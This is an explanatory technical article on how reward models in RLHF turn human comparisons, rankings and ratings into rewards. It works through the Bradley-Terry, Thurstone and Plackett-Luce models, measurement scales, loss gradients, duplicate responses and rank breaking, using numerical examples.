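# Statistical models for comparisons, rankings and ratings in reward learning

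## How human judgments are turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. Developers collect people's judgments of the system's outputs, fit a statistical model to those judgments, and adjust the system so that its outputs score well under the fitted model. Much of the work on RLHF now concerns language models, which take a text (the prompt) and produce another (the response).

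*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments from annotators, who are people or AI models standing in for them, and train a reward model on those judgments. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is then called the "policy", the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

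Developers could instead ask people to write ideal responses and train the policy to imitate them, and the first step usually includes some of this. But good examples are expensive, and qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one.

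A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for better responses. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward modeling as converting descriptive guidelines into a statistical model of this kind. For language models, developers usually build the reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole network until its numbers fit the annotators' answers as well as possible. The measure of fit depends on an assumption about how annotators arrive at their answers.

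The finished reward model has two main uses, policy training and selection. In policy training, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from the starting model. Selection means sampling several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert calls this best-of-N sampling when the user receives the winner, and rejection sampling when developers fine-tune the model on the winners. Selection requires only that the reward model rank the responses to a prompt correctly. Policy training also uses the sizes of the scores, so a reward model that ranks responses correctly but gets the differences between their scores wrong can still make the policy favor some responses too much or too little.

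### Four ways of asking

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, since officeholders change. The annotator preferred the second answer. In what follows, A is the fuller answer, C is the outdated one, and B is an invented response that falls between them and gives only Ramaphosa's name. An annotator could judge these responses in any of four formats.

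| Format | A possible answer | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A is better than B | The better of two responses | The size of the difference; whether either response is good |
| Graded comparison | A is slightly better than B | The better response and a rough degree | How large a difference "slightly" covers; whether either response is good |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C | The order of all three | The sizes of the steps; whether even the first is good |
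| Rating | A gets 5, B gets 4, C gets 1 | A category for each response on its own | Differences inside a category; the distances between categories |

For graded comparisons, Lambert gives a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces the rater to choose. Teams that collect graded comparisons commonly discard how strong each preference was before training and keep only the winner and the loser.

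A ranking compares every pair of responses in it, so ranking three responses gives three comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, people ranked four to nine responses per prompt.

For ratings, Lambert's sample rubric runs from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent". A thumbs-up button is a rating too, with two categories.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical trade-off between comparisons and ratings. A rating can take a single click, while a comparison requires the annotator to hold two items in mind, which is demanding when the items are long texts. But ratings don't separate the best items when many of them receive the maximum score. An annotator who gives both A and B a 5 may still have a clear preference that only a comparison would reveal. Comparisons, in turn, lose information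 about bad responses. A comparison between two wrong answers still produces a winner, and the record doesn't show that the winner is wrong.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

The type of scale determines whether it makes sense to calculate with an answer such as "5". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) drew the distinctions still in use, three of which matter here.

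An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who came in before whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. The ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

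A rating on five ordered points is ordinal, meaning that it records which category is higher but not by how much. Syiem and Velloso (2026) illustrate this in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* by noting that the labels 1 to 5 could be replaced with the letters A to E, or with the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing information. The new numbers change the ratio between the fourth and second categories from 2 to 8, but neither ratio describes the responses.

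Changing the numbers that label the scale points can change which response has the higher average rating. Suppose one response receives two ratings of 3, and another receives a 1 and a 4. With the usual labels, the first has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, but with Syiem and Velloso's substitute labels the second does, 8.5 to 7. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging ratings can reverse the true preference between two text-generating systems in the same way. Averaging assumes that annotators perceive equal steps between the points, which nobody can verify. The paper cites a count in which 31 of 38 papers treated such ratings as an interval scale, and only one of the 31 gave a reason.

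Despite the strict definitions, Stevens granted that averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and held that they are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Researchers still dispute whether sums over many related questions behave like an interval scale. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers widely agree that answers to single questions do not, and one annotator's rating of one response is an answer to a single question.

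### Latent reward, noise and a rule for answering

Statistical models of these answers share three assumptions. Each response has a latent reward, which nobody observes directly. The annotator perceives this reward with random noise. A rule then converts one or more of these noisy values into an answer in the required format.

Giving each response a single latent reward is a substantial assumption. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) contrasts it with giving every pair of responses a separate probability, which for nine responses means 36 unknowns instead of nine. The same reward generates both comparisons and ratings, so a rating of B can change what one should believe about A and C. But if the noise is of the same kind for every response, the assumption rules out cycles, in which annotators on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

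Suppose the latent rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. On one occasion, the noise might be −0.4 for A, +0.9 for B and +0.3 for C, so the annotator perceives 1.6, 1.9 and 0.3. The four rules then work as follows.

- In a comparison of A with B, the annotator picks the higher perceived value. That is B, although A has the higher latent reward.
- In a graded comparison, the perceived gap between B and A is 0.3, which might fall within the range for "slightly better".
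- For a ranking, the annotator sorts the perceived values: B, A, C.
- For ratings, the annotator has cut points that divide the line of perceived values into five bands. With cut points at −0.5, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.75, B gets a 5, A a 4 and C a 2.

A stricter annotator with cut points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 who perceived the same three values would give A and B a 3 each and C a 2, so the ratings would not show the order of A and B. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) builds on this fact. One person's ratings order two items only when one of that person's cut points falls between them, and cut points differ from person to person. The paper concludes that a fine-grained ranking requires far fewer comparisons than ratings.

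Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, state the comparison rule formally. The annotator prefers A to B when

$$r(A) + \epsilon(A) > r(B) + \epsilon(B),$$

where $r$ is the latent reward and $\epsilon$ the noise, drawn separately for each response. Economists call this a random utility model and have used it to explain, among other things, how commuters choose between car and train.

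The rewards 2, 1 and 0 are measured relative to the spread of the noise. If every reward and every noise value doubled, each annotator would give the same answers, so no amount of data could reveal the doubling. Modelers therefore fix the spread of the noise by convention. Zeng and colleagues use the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), which has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a reward gap of 1 is somewhat smaller than the typical error in perceiving a single response.

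The zero is just as arbitrary. Rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would produce the same comparisons as 2, 1 and 0. Statisticians say that comparisons *identify* the differences between rewards but not their level, because changing the differences would change the predicted answers, while adding the same number to every reward would not. A's reward of 2 therefore does not make A twice as good as B, whose reward is 1, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Even treating equal differences in reward as equal steps in quality depends on the assumption about the noise.

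This matters when selecting the highest-scoring responses across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Keeping the five highest scores overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. But annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 0.2 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would not change the probability of any comparison. Its best response would then score 0.8 and be selected. Ratings do contain information about how responses to different prompts compare, provided that annotators apply the scale the same way to every prompt.

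### From answers back to rewards

Reward learning runs the frame backwards, from answers to latent rewards. For comparisons this takes a curve that converts a reward gap into the probability of a choice, known as a link function. With Gumbel noise the curve is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the resulting comparison model is the Bradley-Terry model. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a coin toss. A gap of 1, as between A and B, gives 0.73, and the gap of 2 between A and C gives 0.88.

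Under the logistic curve, the reward gap equals the log-odds of the choice, so taking the log-odds of the probability recovers the gap. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For A against B, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which is the reward gap.

Maximum likelihood is the standard method for finding the gap when only the answers are available. It selects the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose annotators compare A with B four times and pick A the first three times and B the fourth time. That exact sequence has probability 0.063 if the gap is 0, 0.105 if it is 1, and 0.081 if it is 2. The best value is 1.1, the log-odds of three to one. Training a reward model uses the same method on all the prompts at once, but with the network's output in place of a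 freely chosen number for each response. Training maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to maximizing the product of the probabilities.

*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a single answer of "A is better" gives only the order of two responses. Statistical models estimate the gap between them from how often the worse response wins, since a larger gap makes this rarer. These occasional wins set the scale of the rewards, and the link function determines how large a gap corresponds to a given frequency of them.

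The logistic model can't be relied on when the comparisons weren't produced in the way it assumes. Lambert describes a common recipe that builds comparisons out of ratings, by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If A has a 5 and C has a 1, A wins every pair made from those two ratings. For four such wins, the likelihood under the logistic model is 0.60 at the true reward gap of 2, 0.97 at a gap of 5 and higher still at 10. It keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters correctly describes how these data arose. It still ranks A above C, but the distance between them is an artefact of the recipe.

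## Choices between two responses: the Bradley-Terry model

The logistic curve follows from independent Gumbel noise. The annotator perceives the value of response A as $r_A + \epsilon_A$ and that of response B as $r_B + \epsilon_B$, where each standard Gumbel error is below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If $a = e^{r_A}$ and $b = e^{r_B}$, then A's perceived value is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-a\,e^{-x})$, and B's is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-b\,e^{-x})$.

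A wins if its perceived value lands at some point $x$ and B's falls below that point. Summing over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} a\,e^{-x}\exp(-a\,e^{-x})\cdot\exp(-b\,e^{-x})\,dx = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The part before the dot is the probability density of A's perceived value, and the part after it is the probability that B's is lower. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-(a+b)t}\,dt$, which equals $a/(a+b)$. Dividing top and bottom by $a$ gives $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, or $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$.

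For responses A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. A therefore beats B with probability 7.389/10.107 = 0.731 and beats C with probability 7.389/8.389 = 0.881. B also beats C with probability 0.731, because their rewards differ by 1, as those of A and B do.

The formula is older than this derivation. Zermelo used it for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry (1952) arrived at it independently in *The Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. Bradley had taste tests in mind. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that people judge flavors and smells more easily when they consider only a few samples at a time. Luce (1959) derived the formula without assuming any noise, from the axiom that the odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same whatever else is on offer. If that holds, each option can be assigned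 a positive number, and the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its number.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen such derivations. One, from 1967, gives a reason for using the Gumbel distribution. If a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches a Gumbel for many common kinds of stimuli, whereas if it is their average, its distribution approaches a normal. Neither the maximum nor the average obviously describes how someone compares two essays, so the logistic curve is justified more by its convenience and track record than by psychology.

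### Thurstone's Gaussian curve

The psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used normally distributed noise. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the errors are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation $s$ for every item. The difference between two errors then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

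where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. To compare the two models one must first put them on a common scale. Dividing the gap by about 1.7 before applying $\Phi$ keeps the normal curve within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere. The curves still differ in how often they let a much worse response win.

| Reward gap | Worse response wins, logistic | Worse response wins, Gaussian |
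|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% |

At a gap of 6, the lower-scored response wins about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 4,700 under the Gaussian model. The gap inferred from a 75% win rate is nearly the same under both models (1.10 for the logistic and 1.15 for the Gaussian), but a 99.9% win rate implies a gap of 6.9 under the logistic model and 5.3 under the Gaussian.

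Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar, and Bradley cites a comparison of the two on typewriter carbon papers that found the same. Telling the curves apart would require many hundreds of repeated comparisons of a pair in which one option is strongly favored, and reward-model datasets don't contain these. So for such pairs, the size of the fitted gap depends partly on which curve the modeler chose.

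### The loss and its gradient

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Some code uses $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which Lambert shows to be the same quantity.

Let $p$ be the model's predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-p)$ with respect to the chosen response's score and $+(1-p)$ with respect to the rejected one's, so each comparison pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to $1-p$. If the annotator chose A over B, $1-p$ is 0.5 when the model scores them equally, 0.269 when A's score is higher by 1, and 0.007 when it is higher by 5. At a gap of 5, the model already gives the choice a probability of 99.3%, so observing it adds almost no information.

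This fading lets the gap settle at the right value. Suppose the model has reached the true gap of 1 between A and B, and annotators keep choosing A 73.1% of the time. Each of those choices widens the gap with a force of 0.269, while each of the other 26.9% narrows it with a force of 0.731. Multiplying frequency by force gives 0.197 in both directions, so on average the gap doesn't change. If every choice pushed equally hard, A's majority would widen the gap forever. Hamilton and colleagues note that the same balance holds for the whole dataset when each item has its own free score, so at the best fit each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

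Wrong labels have a larger effect on pairs that the model has already ordered with confidence. At a reward gap of 5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.993 for a label that contradicts the model, about 148 times the magnitude for a label that agrees with it. One misclick on an obvious pair can therefore outweigh a hundred correct labels on similar pairs.

### What the model assumes

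The derivation gave each response one latent reward. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat this reward as a fixed number to which each annotator adds a personal bias. The answers look random because these biases differ between annotators. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group this way provided it "is not split in some curious way". If annotators form groups with opposite preferences, a single reward per response can't describe them all.

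The model also assumes that the noise has the same spread for every pair. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows why this matters, using three specimens whose perceived quality fluctuates by different amounts. Judges notice two of the differences equally often, 71% of the time, although one is 50% larger than the other. Thurstone recommended assuming equal spreads only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be the most useful. The standard reward-model loss still assumes equal spreads.

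The errors on A and B within a comparison must be independent. Thurstone identified two ways this can fail. A generous mood raises both perceived values, and contrast with an unusually good specimen lowers the perceived value of the other. A correlation that is constant across pairs does no harm, since it only changes the effective amount of noise. Answers to different comparisons must also be independent, because the likelihood multiplies their probabilities. An annotator who doesn't know that Jacob Zuma left office will misjudge C every time it appears, so ten answers from that person contain less information than ten independent answers would.

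The Bradley-Terry model also leaves no probability for a tie, so the annotator must choose one of the two responses. Thurstone conceded that people's choices probably don't exactly follow the sign of very small perceived differences. When an annotator sees no difference, the dataset still records the forced choice as an ordinary win.

Finally, preferences under the model are transitive in a stronger sense than the absence of cycles. Log-odds add along a chain, so odds multiply. If the odds for A over B and for B over C are both 2.72 to 1, the odds for A over C must be 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39 to 1, which is the probability of 0.881 given above. Annotators who chose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 95% of the time would be coherent, but no set of three rewards reproduces those percentages.

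This last assumption can be tested only when the same pairs are compared more than once. Bradley tests it on a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons covering five of the six possible pairs. Giving each pair its own probability fits the data slightly better than Bradley-Terry, but chance alone would produce a bigger improvement about 36% of the time. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. This exception is worrying for language models, whose responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and format at once.

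### Level and scale

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the differences between their rewards but not the overall level of those rewards. The level a trained network assigns to each prompt therefore comes from its starting weights and whatever it shares across prompts.

The model measures reward gaps relative to the noise. If the noise is $k$ times as large as the standard Gumbel, then $P(A \succ B) = \sigma((r_A - r_B)/k)$. Suppose two groups of annotators compare the same two responses, with $r_A - r_B = 1$. Careful annotators with $k = 0.5$ choose A 88% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 2. Careless annotators with $k = 2$ choose A 62% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 0.5. Rewards fitted to two datasets therefore aren't comparable unless their annotators were equally consistent.

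Earlier statisticians fixed the level and unit of the values by convention. Thurstone set one specimen's value to zero and used the spread of its noise as the unit. Bradley and Terry worked with the exponentials of the values and required them to add up to 1, which gives A, B and C worths of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This fixes the level and keeps the standard logistic noise as the unit. Reward-model training usually doesn't fix the level.

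### One label per pair

Sun and colleagues contrast the use of Bradley-Terry to rank language models with its use in reward modeling. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models. Each model therefore took part in about 26,000 comparisons, which is ample for estimating one score per model. In a reward-model dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response takes on the order of $N \log N$.

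With separate scores, a single win for A over B has no best-fitting finite gap, and neither do the four wins of A over C built from ratings. Ford showed in 1957 that the general condition for finite gaps is that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Bradley alters the taste test to break this condition. If two of the products always beat the other two, the estimated worths of the losers fall to zero, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap. The ratio between the two losers' worths can still be estimated, because each won some comparisons against the other.

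A reward model avoids this problem by generalizing. The network computes scores from the text, so a change that widens the gap between one pair's scores also widens the gaps for similar pairs. Suppose there are 100 prompts with two responses each, one that advises the user to check a recent source and one that doesn't, and annotators choose the response with the advice for 73 of the prompts. If the network can respond only to the presence of the advice, it has to use the same gap for every pair, and the gap that fits best is the log-odds of 73 to 27, about 1. No pair was judged twice, but the 27 choices against the advice limit the gap, as mixed judgments of a single pair would. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an early version by Springall, in which the log of an item's worth is a weighted sum of its measured features.

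The gap for any one pair therefore depends on which other pairs the network treats as similar. A network large enough to memorize every comparison could fit each gap separately and push them all toward infinity. The gradient shrinks as a gap grows, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If a pair always goes one way and its scores are free to move, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as many small steps as reaching 5, so the final value depends on when training stops. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Gaps grow in the same way even in a network that generalizes well if a rule always decides a certain kind of pair the same way, as in the recipe that builds comparisons from ratings of 5 and 1.

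Sun and colleagues proved that a reward model can recover the true reward gaps by generalizing. Their theorem covers a neural network that scores responses from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. It assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, that few preferences are close to certain, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Under these assumptions, as the number of comparisons grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the predicted rewards approach the true rewards up to an additive constant.

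The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. In the bound, the main term shrinks as the number of comparisons raised to a small negative power, which gets closer to zero as the embedding gets longer. For an embedding of 2,000 numbers and a reward of moderate smoothness, the power is about −0.002, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces that term by little more than 1%. Networks probably do much better in practice, since the reward may depend on only a few of those numbers, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. The bound on errors in the gap also contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which is about 5 for A against B and 101 for a pair in which one response wins 99% of the time. The paper therefore advises comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

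### When only the order matters

Best-of-N sampling and rejection sampling need the reward model only to rank responses correctly, not to get the exact differences between their rewards right. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order consistent if it ranks any two responses the way the true reward does. Bradley-Terry aims for order consistency and also for accurate preference probabilities, which may make the problem harder than necessary.

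Their alternative labels every chosen response a win and every rejected one a loss, ignoring which responses were compared with each other. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one response at a time, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. Suppose annotators compare each pair among A, B and C equally often. A then wins 80.6% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19.4%, and the classifier's scores are 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but the gaps are 42% wider than the true gap of 1. The order can also be wrong if some responses face stronger opponents than others, because the classifier, unlike Bradley-Terry, doesn't take the opponent's strength into account. If B were compared only with C, it would win 73% of the time, and if A were compared only with equally good responses, it would win half the time, so the classifier would score B above A.

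The paper also proves that a model that matches the annotators' noisy choices will match the true order, but only under strict conditions. For one choice of the theorem's constants, to guarantee the right order for even 75% of pairs, the model must agree with 99.75% of the labels, and the annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. The evidence for the classifier comes mainly from the experiments.

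The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model stood in for the annotators and supplied the true rewards. The researchers trained small reward models on fixed embeddings, used each to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with the true reward. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, and they stayed ahead at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

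The simulated annotators made errors according to a logistic curve, exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, so a wrong link function can't explain the cases where Bradley-Terry did worse than the classifier. Those must come from how well each method learns from limited, noisy data. The test was selecting responses, which depends only on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them. The result is therefore good evidence for using a classifier to pick responses, but little evidence about using one to train a policy.

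In the same experiments, reward models also improved when the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. Such comparisons have larger reward gaps on average, which makes the labels more reliable. They would also help determine how reward levels compare across prompts, which same-prompt comparisons can't do. But the simulated annotators only had to compare two numbers, so the experiments don't show whether people could judge a good poem against a good tax explanation.

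### Near-certain preferences

Because log-odds add along a chain, an error in one predicted probability carries over to others. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out how large the effect can be. Take three responses X, Y and Z, and a dataset in which X beats Z 99% of the time and Z beats Y 2% of the time. Two training runs learn the second probability exactly but differ slightly on the first: one learns 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. The first run then predicts that X beats Y with probability 0.995, and the second predicts 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first run, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

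This happens because the log-odds are steep near certainty. Moving from 0.9801 to 0.9999 changes the probability by two percentage points but raises the reward gap by 5.3, from 3.9 to 9.2. The gap between Z and Y is −3.9, so the two gaps add up to about 0 in one run and 5.3 in the other. With Thurstone's curve the jump is only slightly smaller, from 0.50 to 0.95. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth link function that rises from 0 to 1 and treats the two responses symmetrically has the same weakness.

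If the two known probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, a change in the first would change the third by more than twice as much in only about 7% of cases. But those cases occur when the known probabilities are near 0 or 1, and preference datasets can contain many obvious pairs. A few dozen similar comparisons can't distinguish a win rate of 98% from one of 99.99%, because upsets occur once in 50 comparisons at the first rate and once in 10,000 at the second. Estimating how often X beats Y would take far fewer comparisons if X and Y were compared directly.

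## Rankings of several responses: the Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and continues until only one remains. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all responses still available. The model is named after Luce, whose axiom leads to this rule, and the statistician R. L. Plackett, who used it in 1975 to analyze rankings.

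For A, B and C, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. A therefore comes first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. With A out of the way, B beats C with probability 0.731, as in a direct comparison, and C takes last place by default. The order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. For $K$ responses, with $y_1$ the best and $y_K$ the worst, the same steps give

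$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

With two responses, the second factor is 1 and the first is the Bradley-Terry probability. The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability, which is a sum with one term for each stage.

An annotator who perceives the value of each response once, with independent Gumbel noise, and then sorts the perceived values produces rankings with exactly these probabilities. The model therefore doesn't require the annotator to choose in stages.

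### Attention and direction

The model assumes that the annotator is as careful about the last places as about the first. People may not be, since deciding which of two poor essays deserves eighth place out of nine is tedious. Suppose an annotator picks the best of A, B and C carefully and orders the other two by coin toss. B then finishes above C in 58% of rankings instead of 73%, and the fitted gap between them is too small. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) restrict their analysis to short rankings for a related reason, citing research on the limits of human memory that includes a recommendation to compare no more than seven options.

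The model also assumes that the annotator works from the top down. Eliminating the worst response first, then the worst of the rest, gives a different model, even if each choice follows the same formula with the signs of the rewards reversed.

| Order | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.216 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.029 |
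| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The order A, B, C is equally likely in both columns only because the three rewards are evenly spaced. An annotator who works from the bottom puts A first 70% of the time, compared with 67% for one who works from the top. The two models still agree on every pair. For example, the probabilities of the three orders with A above B add up to 0.731 in either column. A comparison of two responses can't distinguish the models, because choosing the better response is the same as rejecting the worse one.

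### Irrelevant alternatives

Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of picking A over B are 2.72 to 1 regardless of the other options. This is Luce's axiom again, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how it fails, using three guesses at someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of all people prefer dogs, half should still choose "dog" after "feline" is added to the list. But if the three words have equal rewards, the model predicts that only a third will.

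A near-copy of A causes the same problem. If A′ rewords A and also has a reward of 2, the chance that either A or A′ comes first is 14.778/18.496 = 0.799, up from 0.665 for A alone, although A′ is no better than A. B's chance of coming first falls from 0.245 to 0.147. An annotator who prefers B to A has no reason to prefer A′ to B, because the annotator's errors about A and A′ are nearly the same. The model draws these errors independently, which gives the same content two chances at a favorable error.

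Near-copies are common when one language model writes every response to a prompt. A factual question allows little variety, so if a model answers a question about the South African president nine times, most of the responses may be rewordings of one answer. Sampling at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favor its most likely words, reduces variety further. Near-copies are less common when prompts are open-ended or responses come from several models.

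Near-copies distort the fitted rewards differently depending on what annotators report. Suppose annotators see A, A′ and B, regard the first two as the same, and prefer them to B 73.1% of the time. If they report only their favorite, A and A′ each win 36.6% of the time and B wins 26.9%. The fitted gap between A and B is then log(36.6/26.9), or 0.31, instead of log(73.1/26.9), or 1. One more near-copy of A would make the gap negative and put B ahead.

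Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in a trained reward model. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They simulated annotators by prompting GPT-4 to pick a favorite, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases. When each of 800 training queries contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When each query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The 70% was split among the three GPT-4 answers, so each won less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but because it used one prompt and a lopsided set of responses, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs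 in ordinary datasets.

With complete rankings, duplicates instead make the Plackett-Luce model overestimate the gap. Suppose annotators rank A, A′ and B, and always place the two copies next to each other. Whenever A comes first, A′ is certain to beat B, but the likelihood treats this as a second, independent judgment. The fitted gap rises to 1.33. A and A′ each still finish above B in 73.1% of the rankings, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pairs from these rankings finds the correct gap of 1.

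### Splitting a ranking into pairs

This is one argument for splitting each ranking into all its pairs and applying the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair, instead of using the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022.

Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. If A finishes above B and B above C, then A must finish above C. Knowing one result also changes the probability of another. A finishes above C in 88% of all rankings, but in 91% of those where it finishes above B. The split loss multiplies the pair probabilities as if each came from a separate judgment. It also discards the links between one annotator's answers, which could help distinguish types of annotators.

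Despite this, splitting is *consistent* for complete rankings under Plackett-Luce, meaning that with enough data the fitted reward gaps approach the true ones. This is because A finishes above B with probability 0.731 whether or not C is in the ranking, a property that *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) calls internal consistency. Each pair on its own follows Bradley-Terry, so the average gradient is zero at the true rewards. Dependence between pairs makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change the values it approaches.

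Splitting a ranking into pairs can fail when the annotator gives only part of the ranking. Suppose annotators mark only the worst of A, B and C, and the developers record a win over it for each of the other two. C is worst 70.2% of the time and A 5.3%, so the recorded odds for A over C are about 13 to 1. The true odds are 7.4 to 1, so the fitted gap is about 2.6 instead of 2, however much data the developers collect. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe this as a general problem with extracting every available pair from partial orderings and weighting the pairs equally.

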